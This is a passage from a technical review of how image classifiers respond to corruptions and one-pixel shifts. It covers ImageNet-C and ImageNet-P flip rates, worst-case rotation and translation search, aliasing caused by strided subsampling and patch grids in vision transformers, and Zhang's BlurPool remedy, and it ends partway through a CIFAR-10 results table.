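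BiT is far more accurate than the older ResNeXt-101 that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested and has a lower mCE, but its predictions flip more often, with an mFR of 50.0 against 43.2. Different researchers measured the two models, so differences in procedure may explain some of this gap.

In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 network designs with closely matched training settings. Under these settings, convolutional networks beat transformers of similar size on both benchmarks. The transformer ViT-B/16 changed its prediction in 9.9% of ImageNet-P comparisons with the matched settings and in 6.6% with the usual transformer recipe, which includes more ways of altering the training images. The usual recipe also raised its clean accuracy from 66.7% to 75.1%.

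The same five designs led both of Tang and colleagues' rankings: ResNeXt-101, WideResNet-101, ResNet-152, ResNet-101 and RepVGG-B3. Their order was the same in both, except that the last two swapped places. Only three of them were also in the top five for clean accuracy.

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no ImageNet-P scores. The newest scores found are from *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* (March 2024), in which Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio tested two ResNets and CCT, a compact transformer. Their best model, a CCT, had an mCE of 52.8 and an mFR of 31.9, both much worse than Noisy Student's. Work on current models uses other tests. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) uses its own stability scores for the image models CLIP and DINOv2, and *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) counts changed answers in vision-language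 models. It is therefore unknown whether mCE and mFR still move together in such models.

### Separating the two scores from clean accuracy

Comparing networks of different accuracy cannot show whether resisting corruption makes predictions more stable, because wider margins can improve both corruption resistance and stability. Among the seven networks of 2019, clean error predicts mFR as well as mCE does, both with a rank correlation of 0.96. Clean error predicts mT5D better than mCE does, with a correlation of 0.89 compared with 0.82.

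Subtracting clean error from the corruption score also doesn't show whether corruption-resistant networks flip less. The rank correlation between relative mCE and mFR is only 0.04 for the seven networks, but relative mCE favours inaccurate networks, which have less accuracy to lose. AlexNet has the best relative mCE of the seven and the second-worst mFR.

A larger set of networks allows a better test. Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions*, list both scores for 19 existing transformers. The rank correlation is 0.96 between mCE and mFR, 0.90 between clean error and mFR, and 0.87 between clean error and mCE. A partial correlation estimates how much of the first figure remains once clean error is taken into account:

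(0.96 − 0.90 × 0.87) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.87²)) ≈ 0.82

A strong link remains between mCE and mFR. For example, DeiT-S and PVT-Small are both 79.9% accurate, but DeiT-S has a lower mCE (54.6 versus 66.9) and a lower mFR (36.9 versus 45.1). The 19 networks are not independent cases, since many are small, medium and large versions of the same design.

The results of Vaish and colleagues make it possible to hold the design fixed. They trained each of their three networks in eight to eleven ways, mostly with different methods of altering the training pictures. Their table labels the flip score "mFP", but its values are relative to AlexNet, as the familiar 58.0 for an ordinary ResNet-50 shows. The rank correlations within each design are:

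| Network | Versions | mCE with mFR | Clean error with mFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9 | 0.85 | −0.30 |
| ResNet-50 | 11 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| CCT | 8 | 0.88 | 0.03 |

Clean error barely predicts flip rate here, but mCE still does, so accuracy on clean images can't fully explain why mCE and flip rate move together. Overlap between the benchmarks may also contribute. Six of ImageNet-P's ten perturbations, including noise, snow and brightness, also appear in ImageNet-C in stronger form, so a training method that helps with noise can improve both scores.

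Some training methods nevertheless improve corruption robustness while raising the flip rate. Vaish and colleagues found that AugMix cut ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 72.0 but raised its mFR from 58.0 to 60.9. APR-SP, which mixes the frequency content of images, had a similar effect. In both cases mT5D improved, so the top-five lists became steadier while the first answer changed more often. Batch normalisation had the reverse effect on VGG-19.

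Flip scores can also depend heavily on how researchers implement a method. Hendrycks and colleagues reported an mFR of 37.4 for their ResNet-50 with AugMix, 23.5 points below the figure from Vaish and colleagues. The two mCE scores, 68.4 and 72.0, differ by only 3.6 points.

Guo and colleagues list an mFR gap almost as wide between two ResNet-50s, one trained with a method called EWS and the other with ANT. EWS has an mFR of 30.9 and ANT 53.2, although their clean accuracies (77.3% and 76.1%) and mCE scores (58.7 and 63.0) are closer. EWS flips about as rarely as the best of the 19 transformers, which is 6.6 percentage points more accurate and has an mCE of 46.1. Tang and colleagues found that adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to fool the network, made convolutional networks steadier on ImageNet-P but less accurate on ImageNet-C.

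## Experiments that shift an image by one pixel

Translation is one of ImageNet-P's ten perturbation types. Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss studied small shifts more closely in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, which they released in 2018 and expanded for a journal in 2019. They drew 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet's validation set and made two versions of each, differing by one pixel in position or size. They gave both versions to six pretrained convolutional networks, three from Keras (VGG16, ResNet-50 and InceptionResNetV2) and three from PyTorch (VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121).

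### Four protocols and two measures

These networks expect an input of fixed size, typically 224 by 224 pixels, but photographs come in many sizes. Azulay and Weiss fitted them to the input in four ways:

- **Moved crop.** They cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to the input size and then moved the square diagonally by one pixel. Networks train on crops like these, so the pictures look familiar. But the shift replaces one row and one column, about 0.9% of the pixels, so new content at the edge could contribute to a flip.
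- **Black surroundings.** They shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it at random on a black background and moved it by one pixel. Nothing enters or leaves the picture, so new content cannot explain a flip. However, a square photograph fills only a fifth of the input, which is unusual in the training data.
- **Filled-in surroundings.** They replaced each black pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels from the photograph. This removes the hard black edge, but the photograph is still small and its surroundings are still artificial.
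- **One-pixel resizing.** They kept the photograph in place on the black background and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101. This tests a change of scale, so it gives no direct evidence about shifts.

The first measure is the probability of a top-1 change, which is the flip probability for these pairs. The second is the mean absolute change, which is the average size of the change, up or down, in the probability of the first image's most likely class between the first image and the second.

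The mean absolute change helps to show whether flips come only from near-ties. If "beagle" falls from 41% to 39% and "basset" overtakes it, the probability of "beagle" has moved by only 2 percentage points, whereas a fall from 90% to 10% is a change of 80 points. A large average makes it less likely that near-ties explain all the flips, but does not rule this out, because images that keep their top class also contribute to the average. The measure also depends on calibration, as does any score based on probabilities.

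| Network | Flips, moved crop | Flips, black surroundings | Mean change, moved crop | Mean change, black surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% | 3.8 points | 6.0 points |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% | 4.0 points | 8.6 points |
| DenseNet-121, PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% | 4.5 points | 7.9 points |
| VGG16, Keras | 5% | 11% | 2.7 points | 3.0 points |
| ResNet-50, Keras | 14% | 29% | 5.8 points | 9.3 points |

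The 30% figure often cited from this paper comes from shrunken, embedded photographs. When the crop was moved instead, the PyTorch networks flipped on only 6% to 7% of pairs. With 1,000 pictures, a rate of 6% is uncertain by about 1.5 points either way, so this test can't distinguish the three PyTorch networks. The two ResNet-50s clearly differ, even though they share a basic design.

Other measurements support the lower figure for familiar pictures. ResNet-50 flips on about 4.8% of the translation steps in ImageNet-P. Shifman and Weiss, who also moved the crop window, found that a random one-pixel shift changed the network's prediction 5.5% of the time.

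### Typical and atypical pictures

Black surroundings roughly doubled or tripled the flips. One pixel is a larger fraction of the width of a photograph 100 pixels wide than of one that fills the input, but this probably explains little of the increase. When Shifman and Weiss raised the shift from one pixel to three, ResNet-50's flip rate rose only from 5.5% to 6.9%.

Azulay and Weiss argue that the networks are stable mainly on pictures that resemble their training data. In the 2018 version, they varied the size of the embedded photograph. Newer networks flipped on about 10% of pairs when the photograph nearly filled the input, and on almost 30% when it was about 100 pixels wide. Accuracy also fell when the photographs were shown at half size and in random positions. The newer networks got fewer than half right, while three people who judged 200 pictures did as well as before. Some of the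 extra flips may therefore occur because the pictures are harder for the networks, since more errors create more chances for flips.

They also added noise to ordinary crops. The noise moved with the picture, so the two versions still differed only by a one-pixel shift. Predictions flipped more often as the noise grew stronger, which links flips to unfamiliar pictures even when the pictures have no black border and have not been shrunk.

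For the journal version, Azulay and Weiss compared each test picture with the ten training pictures most similar to it. The flip probability was near zero for pictures with very similar training examples and about 0.3 for the least typical ones. A network's confidence in its first answer also predicted flips, but apparently less well. Typicality and confidence are related, because a network is usually more confident about a picture when it has trained on many like it. Comparing typical and atypical pictures with equal margins would separate the two effects better.

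### Photographer's bias and the limits of random crops

Training on random crops has had limited success in making networks stable under shifts, even though the networks receive each photograph in many positions. Azulay and Weiss attribute this partly to photographer's bias, the tendency of people to frame a given subject in similar ways. They marked the eyes of Tibetan terriers in pictures by hand and found that the distance between the eyes and the position of their midpoint were both far from evenly spread. They then tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes using the dataset's bounding boxes, which mark where objects are. For more than 900 classes, the test rejected an even spread of positions and sizes, with a P value below 10⁻¹⁰.

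That test shows that a bias exists but does not measure its strength, since a large sample can produce a small P value even when the bias is weak. An even spread is also a demanding standard, because an object that fills half the width of a picture cannot have its centre near the left or right edge without being cut off.

The number of possible shifts is another obstacle. Modern networks shrink their feature maps by a total factor of about 60 in each direction. Azulay and Weiss calculate that a network unable to generalise from one shift to another would need 60² = 3,600 versions of every training picture to become fully invariant to shifts. This is a worst case, because real networks generalise to some extent. Making the network invariant to rotations and changes of size as well would multiply the number.

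Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, separated the effects of position and size in the standard random crop, which varies both. Their ResNet-18 was 63.5% accurate on ImageNet without random cropping, 70.1% with it, and 69.1% with only random shifts of up to 30% of the image's width and height. A network with built-in shift invariance should have gained much less from the shifts. Yet training with the standard random crops and mirror images made the network's internal features only slightly more stable when an image was shifted. Most of the gain in stability came from training on the photographs themselves.

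Training a network on shifted images may not make it consistent under shifts on unfamiliar images. Azulay and Weiss found that heavier augmentation (training on more altered images) was only a partial solution on CIFAR-10. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020), a ResNet-18 trained on randomly shifted CIFAR-10 images became less consistent under shifts as larger patches of the test images were missing. Turning the images upside down also reduced its consistency.

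Two studies report different results on how well learned invariance holds up on unfamiliar data. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) reports that it "deteriorates rapidly" when the test moves from handwritten digits to pictures of clothing. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) reports that invariance to rotation "mildly generalizes" to unfamiliar data. The studies test different changes and use different measures, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

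Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, found evidence that networks can transfer invariance to new objects. They trained networks to recognise small objects at one place on a black canvas, then tested them with the same objects all over the canvas. Without pretraining, AlexNet and VGG16 performed at chance. Every network did better after pretraining on ImageNet, even though the new objects looked very different from ImageNet photographs. Biscione and Bowers suggest that random crops during pretraining were responsible.

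Their result concerns average accuracy over large movements, and this average can be high even if the network's answer sometimes changes between neighbouring positions. The accuracy is also easily lost. After networks had learned to recognise a set of rendered 3D objects anywhere on the canvas with at least 95% accuracy, further training with the objects in one place reduced their accuracy across the canvas to 79.6%.

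### Searching over rotations and translations

Azulay and Weiss chose each change without looking at the network's prediction, whereas Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2017), in *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, searched for changes that made a network fail. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and 24 pixels for ImageNet. These limits are far larger than a one-pixel shift.

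For the final version, published in 2019 as *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, they tried five horizontal positions, five vertical positions and 31 angles, or 775 combinations per picture. A picture counted as correct in the worst case only if the network classified it correctly at every combination. With standard training, accuracy was:

| Test pictures | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
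|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| Random shift | 98.6% | 88.5% | 73.2% |
| Worst shift | 89.8% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Random rotation | 95.7% | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Worst rotation | 71.0% | 24.7% | 45.0% |
| Random shift and rotation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst shift and rotation | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Searching for the worst shift gives lower accuracy than choosing a shift at random, because a single failure makes the whole picture count as an error. If a network misclassifies a picture at one of 25 positions, the picture adds 1/25 of an error to the average over random shifts but a full error to the worst-case score. Adding positions to the search can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it, while average accuracy may stay the same. On ImageNet, a random shift lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, and the worst of the 25 shifts lowered it by 15.5.

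Shifman and Weiss isolate this effect for flips, using the same ResNet-50 and the same kind of shift. At a shift size of one pixel, a random shift changed 5.5% of answers, but 13.6% of pictures had at least one allowed shift that changed the answer. At nine pixels, the figures were 8.4% and 30.2%. The 30.2% comes from searching the allowed shifts, so it measures something very different from Azulay and Weiss's 30% for embedded pictures.

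Newer networks also change their predictions when an image shifts. Michaeli and Soudry found in 2025 that a random circular shift changed 8.6% of the predictions of XCiT-Small, a vision transformer. Its accuracy fell from 82.0% on unshifted images to 70.9% under the worst shift.

Engstrom and colleagues reduced ImageNet accuracy to 47.8% by trying just ten random combinations of shift and rotation per picture and keeping the worst. Accuracy on a single random try was 63.4%, so if failures were independent across tries, accuracy would have fallen to about 1% (0.634¹⁰). Failures must therefore be concentrated in certain pictures. An attack that followed the gradient of the network's error reduced accuracy only to 63.1%, because the error rises and falls irregularly with position and angle, and the attack often got stuck at a harmless combination.

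Training with random crops helps against shifts found by searching for the worst case. Without crops, ImageNet accuracy at the worst shift was 45.2% instead of 60.4%, a much larger effect than the slight change in average feature stability that Bouchacourt and colleagues observed. Adding random rotations and larger shifts to the training raised accuracy at the worst combination of rotation and shift from 26.0% to 95.8% on MNIST and from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only from 31.4% to 32.9% on ImageNet. The ImageNet network also lost ten points of accuracy on unaltered pictures, and its accuracy at the worst shift fell to 45.7%.

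In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), averaging the feature maps made a convolutional network much more robust to shifts but did not help with rotation or scaling. All versions of the network lost accuracy steadily as the rotation increased from 0 to 20 degrees.

### The dispute over embedded pictures

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, object that embedding a shrunken photograph makes the test picture very different from those used in training. The flips may therefore be due more to the unfamiliar input than to the shift. They point out that in Azulay and Weiss's results, networks became more stable as the embedded photograph approached its usual size.

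In their own test, Gu and colleagues shifted images by moving the crop window, which avoids leaving empty space that must be filled artificially. They trained 12 network designs to recognise 23 classes of object in video frames, once from scratch and once after pretraining on ImageNet. They then measured how many correctly classified images were still classified correctly after a small shift. More accurate networks were more stable, which contradicts the conclusion in the 2018 version of Azulay and Weiss's paper that newer networks are less invariant to shifts. Part of this correlation may come from the pretraining, which raised the range of accuracies from 72.5–80.4% to 83.9–88.7%.

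The journal version also weakens the 2018 conclusion. The Keras ResNet-50 flipped far more often than the older VGG16, but in PyTorch the two were nearly equal. Lee, Yang and Wang (2020), in *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, also describe accurate networks such as ResNet-50 as more fragile than AlexNet. They moved cut-out objects across a white background, which kept the objects' pixels identical in every picture, and compared the networks' internal features. For the larger objects, the average similarity to the features of a centred object was 0.961 in ResNet-50's final layer and 0.977 in AlexNet's second-last layer. In AlexNet's final layer it was only 0.955, so ResNet-50 was the more stable of the two when final layers were compared.

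Azulay and Weiss answer the objection to embedding by distinguishing full from partial invariance. A fully invariant classifier gives the same answer to any pattern and its shifted copy, even if its training pictures included nothing similar. One example would be a classifier that uses only the picture's power spectrum, which records how much coarse and fine detail the picture contains but not where it is. A partially invariant classifier is stable only for patterns similar to its training pictures. If convolution provided invariance by design, that invariance should also hold for a small photograph on a black background.

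Networks can meet this standard, at least for circular shifts. In the CIFAR-10 tests of *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, a network built for exact invariance stayed 100% consistent even on upside-down pictures and pictures with missing patches. The embedding results are therefore good evidence that ordinary convolutional networks lack full invariance. The moved-crop results are better for estimating how often predictions flip on ordinary photographs, since the embedding results give a poor estimate of that rate.

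Engstrom and colleagues' results suggest that unfamiliar borders don't fully explain the loss of accuracy when images shift. They trained networks on ImageNet pictures with black padding, so that shifts and rotations cut nothing off. The standard network was 73.6% accurate on unshifted padded pictures but 28.0% accurate at the worst shift. For a network also trained on random shifts and rotations in the tested range, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 45.3%.

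## Why subsampling makes networks sensitive to shifts

A shift should not change the class scores if the feature maps move with the picture and the last stage only averages them, as ResNet-50 does with global average pooling. Kunihiko Fukushima reasoned this way in the 1980s about the neocognitron, a forerunner of today's convolutional networks. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss show that this reasoning is correct if every stride in the network is one, but fails if the network subsamples, which means that a layer with a larger stride drops entries from its feature maps.

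### Why a stride of one gives exact invariance

Let r(x) be the response of a feature detector at position x, which is one entry in a feature map. Shift the picture circularly by δ pixels, and let the filters wrap around the edges too. Without subsampling, the new response at x is r(x − δ). Therefore

Σₓ r(x − δ) = Σₓ r(x)

because both sides add up the same numbers in a different order. The average of the map stays the same, and so does every class score that depends only on such averages. The network may also include nonlinear steps, such as setting negative values to zero, as long as it treats every position alike. Nothing in the proof depends on training, so it holds for unfamiliar pictures too.

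Azulay and Weiss tested this on CIFAR-10 with two networks similar to AlexNet, one with subsampling and one without. Both were about 80% accurate. They rescaled the test pictures to sizes not used in training and placed them on a black background. Only the network without subsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts. This is good evidence that subsampling is the cause, but removing it takes much more computation for larger pictures. Without subsampling, a network that normally halves the width and height of its maps five times would have 1,024 times as many entries in its last maps.

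### How a stride of two loses a feature

Suppose a detector responds only when a dog's eye is exactly at the centre of the detector's field of view. Its output map contains a 1 at the position of the eye and 0 everywhere else. A stride of two keeps only the even positions, so it keeps the 1 if the eye is at position 4. If the picture shifts by one pixel and the eye moves to position 5, the stride drops the 1, and later layers receive no sign of the eye.

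A detector with a broader response avoids this. Suppose that it gives 2 at the eye and 1 on either side:

| Detector's response | Kept values, eye at an even position | Kept values, eye at an odd position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (total 1) | none above zero (total 0) |
| 1, 2, 1 | 2 (total 2) | 1 and 1 (total 2) |

Max pooling, a common way to shrink a feature map, keeps the largest value in each block. In Richard Zhang's example from *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, max pooling with blocks of two turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the input circularly by one place changes the output to 1, 1, 1, 1, which doubles its average.

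A shift of two pixels would have caused no trouble in any of these examples, because it moves the kept values by one place. *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms* (Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues, 1992) states the general rule that, in systems that combine convolution with subsampling, shifting the input simply shifts the output only if the input shift is a multiple of every subsampling factor. Each further layer with a stride of two doubles the required shift, so after five such layers it is 32 pixels.

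InceptionResNetV2 has a total subsampling factor of 60, according to Azulay and Weiss, so its design guarantees exact invariance only when an image shifts by a multiple of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is 1 in 3,600 translations. All other translations, including every one-pixel shift, may still leave the prediction unchanged, but without a guarantee. In the VGG-based networks of *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, accuracy peaked at shifts that matched the pooling stride and dipped in between.

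### The sampling theorem and shiftable responses

By the sampling theorem, evenly spaced samples are enough to rebuild a signal exactly if there are more than two of them for each cycle of its finest pattern. With a stride of two, the finest pattern must therefore repeat over more than four pixels.

Stripes one pixel wide break this rule. If their brightness alternates between 1 and 0, keeping every second pixel gives 1, 1, 1, 1, and after a one-pixel shift it gives 0, 0, 0, 0. The stripes become a uniform bright or dark area, a distortion called aliasing. A detector that responds at a single position causes the same problem, because its output is an isolated spike, which contains very fine detail.

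Simoncelli and colleagues call a subsampled response shiftable if the kept values are enough to calculate the response at every other position. In Azulay and Weiss's notation,

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

where the xᵢ are the kept positions and B is a fixed function that sets how much each kept value contributes at a given distance. A response is shiftable exactly when subsampling causes no aliasing. The kept values themselves may still change when the picture shifts.

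Azulay and Weiss prove that global pooling over a shiftable map is shift-invariant. Adding up both sides over all positions gives

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

Here K is the total of B over all positions. K is the same for every kept position because moving B does not change its total. The left-hand side is the sum over the full map, which a shift does not change, so the sum of the kept values cannot change either.

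A map can have a steady total without being shiftable. Simoncelli and colleagues prove that a response is shiftable if and only if the sum of the squares of its kept values stays the same under shifts, for every possible input. The detector with response 1, 2, 1 fails this test. Its kept values always add up to 2, but their squares add up to 4 at even positions and 2 at odd ones. This difference matters if another nonlinear layer processes the map before the final average.

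### Why blurring before subsampling is not enough

One remedy is to blur each map before subsampling it, as Zhang's BlurPool layer does, because blurring removes fine detail. Linear filters cannot restore that detail, but most networks also apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which can create new fine detail by replacing negative values with zero. For example, if the layer first subtracts 5 from every value, only values that were above 5 remain nonzero after ReLU.

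Azulay and Weiss show the effect with a single spike in two neighbouring positions:

| Step | Spike in the middle | Total | Spike one place to the left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Blur with (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 16 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 |
| Keep every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 |
| Apply a threshold at 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 6 |

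After subsampling, the two maps have equal totals, but one contains two medium values and the other a single large one. The threshold removes the medium values and leaves the large one at 6. Subtracting 5 would instead reduce the large value to 1, but either way one map's total is zero and the other's is not.

This blur is imperfect, since the squares of the kept values add up to 32 in one case and 38 in the other, but a better blur does not solve the problem. Azulay and Weiss repeat the example with an ideal filter, which removes all detail too fine for the stride. After subsampling, one spike becomes a single 1, and the other becomes two values of about 0.64 with smaller positive and negative values around them. Both sets of values add up to 1, but a threshold between 0.64 and 1 keeps the single 1 and removes everything in the other map.

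After a stride of two, a one-pixel shift of the picture is only half a step on the smaller map. Applying ReLU to each entry preserves whole-step shifts exactly but can distort half-step ones. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives the general condition that a layer equivariant to whole-pixel shifts is equivariant to all translations if and only if it does not alias. Whether a ReLU layer aliases on a given picture depends on the network's learned weights and thresholds, so blurring alone cannot guarantee invariance. Blurring can guarantee it in a network that uses a stride of one until a single subsampling step at the very end, because no nonlinear layer follows that step.

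### Where sensitivity appears inside trained networks

Azulay and Weiss measured how sensitivity changes with depth by training new readout layers on three pretrained networks, to classify ImageNet pictures from the features at a chosen depth. They then moved the crop by one pixel. With features from early layers, the prediction changed less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. They attribute the rise to the combination of subsampling and nonlinear steps, but the experiment does not separate their effects, since deeper features have passed through more of both.

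Zhang traced the first loss of equivariance in a 13-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 to the first subsampling step. He split each max-pooling layer into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then subsampling. For every possible circular shift, he compared the features of the shifted image with a shifted copy of the original features. The two matched exactly through every convolution, ReLU and maximum before the first subsampling step. After it, they matched exactly only for shifts of an even number of pixels, and each later subsampling step doubled the spacing of the shifts that still gave an exact match.

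Some networks are affected more than others. Azulay and Weiss show feature maps for one moving object. The last layer of VGG16 has a blurred response whose total appears to stay steady as the object moves. Two newer networks have sharper responses, which are strong at some positions of the object and absent at others.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer subsamples in its first step, when it uses the same weights to turn each patch of the image into a list of numbers, called a token. Michaeli and Soudry point out that this step is a convolution whose filter width and stride both equal the patch width. If the patches are 16 pixels wide, a one-pixel shift moves one column of pixels from each patch into the next and shifts the remaining pixels within the patch, so every token can change. A blur strong enough for such a large stride would remove much of the image's fine detail.

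*Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2023) shows that dividing a row of pixels into patches L pixels long can produce L possible sets of tokens, one for each starting point of the grid. Square patches 16 pixels wide give 16², or 256, possible sets, so only 1 in 256 shifts reproduces the original set, with the tokens in new positions.

The usual grid uses only one of these sets, and the others contain useful information. Kubaty, Blazhko and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass*, applied the patch step at every pixel and let the network combine all the resulting sets into one prediction. This raised the accuracy of six ImageNet classifiers by 0.34 to 1.13 percentage points without retraining, but the researchers did not count flips. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*,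 found that the position of the grid also matters when a network labels individual pixels. Averaging over four grid positions improved the results of the image models DINOv2 and DINOv3.

In the later layers, normalisation and attention across the whole picture are both shift-equivariant, according to *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Soselia and colleagues, 2023). Michaeli and Soudry write that the usual normalisation, which rescales each token separately, breaks equivariance. The two statements are compatible because Ding and colleagues consider shifts by whole tokens, while Michaeli and Soudry also include shifts by fractions of a token. Some transformers, such as Swin, limit attention to small windows and merge neighbouring tokens between stages. Both steps depend on a fixed grid, which makes the network more sensitive to shifts.

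Position embeddings are a separate cause. Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so the original vision transformer adds a learned vector to each token according to its place in the grid. If the picture shifts by exactly one patch, the same patches appear in new places and receive different vectors. Even the 1 in 256 shifts that preserve the patches can therefore change the network's output.

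Networks rely on this information. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) studied four transformers with such vectors. They identified the internal features that carry position and shuffled them between patches. ImageNet accuracy fell by 24 to 31 percentage points, although the picture was unchanged. Shuffling disturbs the network far more than a small shift, which moves all the patches together.

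Recent models use rotary embeddings, which give attention only the offset between two patches, and that offset stays the same when both patches move together. But Mannes and colleagues found that these models still compute absolute position from the image border. A simple classifier using features from early in the network could identify the row or column of a border patch 95–100% of the time, compared with 14–56% for interior patches. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO saw*, also found position information in the output of DINOv3, which uses rotary embeddings. This information was much weaker in CLIP and in transformers trained on labelled images. No position embedding can prevent a one-pixel shift from changing the contents of the patches.

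Removing position information altogether could reduce accuracy. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) reports that position information helps on datasets where objects tend to appear in particular places, but not on others. ImageNet has this kind of bias, so a network trained on it may gain accuracy from the same cues that make the network sensitive to shifts.

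### From changed features to changed answers

Aliasing explains why features change when a picture shifts, but not how often the change is large enough to flip the top-1 prediction. Ding and colleagues trained a small vision transformer, ViT-S, whose tokens can all change under a shift of a few pixels. It still gave 86.6% of the shifted pictures the same class as the originals. Random shifts of up to 15 pixels lowered its accuracy only from 75.5% to 75.0%, so the flips had little net effect on accuracy.

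The size of the stride does not reliably predict which network is steadier. Michaeli and Soudry compared worst-case shift accuracy in several transformers. ViT-Base, which has one large stride at the start, was affected most by crop shifts of up to six pixels. Under shifts of at most one pixel, made by interpolating between pixels, it did better than Swin and two other networks, all of which subsample in several smaller steps. ViT-Base has at least three times as many parameters as those networks, which may have helped.

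The proofs apply only when the content of the picture moves without changing, which rules out crop shifts. A perfectly shift-invariant network's prediction can still flip when a picture becomes slightly brighter or noisier, because the pixel values themselves change.

Azulay and Weiss's proof applies only partly to an animal's movement. They extend it to pictures in which different regions shift by different amounts, as long as the responses are shiftable and each detector's field of view stays within one region. But an animal that turns its head also changes shape and reveals new surfaces, and detectors in deep layers usually cover much of the picture. In one of Azulay and Weiss's videos, InceptionResNetV2's score for the correct class dropped abruptly when an otter changed its posture very slightly. Both aliasing and the change in the otter's appearance may have contributed to the drop.

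## Blurring before subsampling

Average pooling, one of the oldest ways to shrink a feature map, replaces each block of values with its average, so it blurs the map while subsampling it. Max pooling gave better accuracy and largely replaced it, and researchers came to treat the two as alternatives. Richard Zhang combined them in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019). His method changes only the layers that subsample and adds no trainable weights.

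### How BlurPool works

Max pooling is equivalent to taking the maximum over a window at every position and then subsampling. Only the subsampling breaks shift equivariance, so Zhang blurs the feature map between the two steps.

For the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 from the previous section, the dense maximum over pairs of neighbours is 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 if the row wraps around. Subsampling keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh of these values. After a one-place shift, it keeps the other four. The blur replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours before any values are lost:

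| Blur weights | Output for the original row | Output after a one-place shift |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
| 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 0.625, 0.875, 0.625, 0.875 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

With either blur, the output averages 0.75 both times. The individual values still differ by up to 0.25 with the short filter and 0.125 with the long one, and a later ReLU can enlarge such differences, as in the threshold example above.

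Zhang calls the combined blur and subsampling BlurPool. For a convolution with a stride of two, he computes the convolution at every position, applies ReLU and then uses BlurPool. For average pooling, he simply substitutes a stronger blur. He tested three main filters:

- **Rect-2**, with weights 1, 1, is the blur that average pooling already uses.
- **Tri-3**, with weights 1, 2, 1, is the short filter in the table.
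- **Bin-5**, with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, is the long one and removes the most fine detail.

The weights are divided by their total, so a uniform area keeps its brightness. For a two-dimensional map, Zhang multiplies the horizontal weights by the vertical ones, so Tri-3 gives the central value a weight of 4/16, its four direct neighbours 2/16 each and the corners 1/16 each.

Computing a layer at every position before subsampling adds computation. Zhang therefore left the first strided convolution of the ResNets, DenseNet and MobileNet unblurred, because it runs on the full-resolution image, so those networks can still alias in their first layer. In a small VGG network, dense max pooling and a blur filter seven values wide together increased running time by 12.3%.

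### Results on CIFAR-10

In the 13-layer VGG network that Zhang examined layer by layer, Bin-5 removed the sharp losses of equivariance at the subsampling steps. Features followed the image's movement much more closely, up to and including the class scores. The learned filters also became smoother, although Zhang had set only the blur in advance.

He trained the network both with and without random shifts of the training pictures. Accuracy here is for randomly shifted test pictures, and consistency is for circular shifts:

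| Blur | Accuracy, trained without shifts | Consistency, trained without shifts | Accuracy, trained with shifts | Consistency, trained with shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 88.1% | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Rect-2 | 89.3% | 90.5% | 93.7% | 97.6% |
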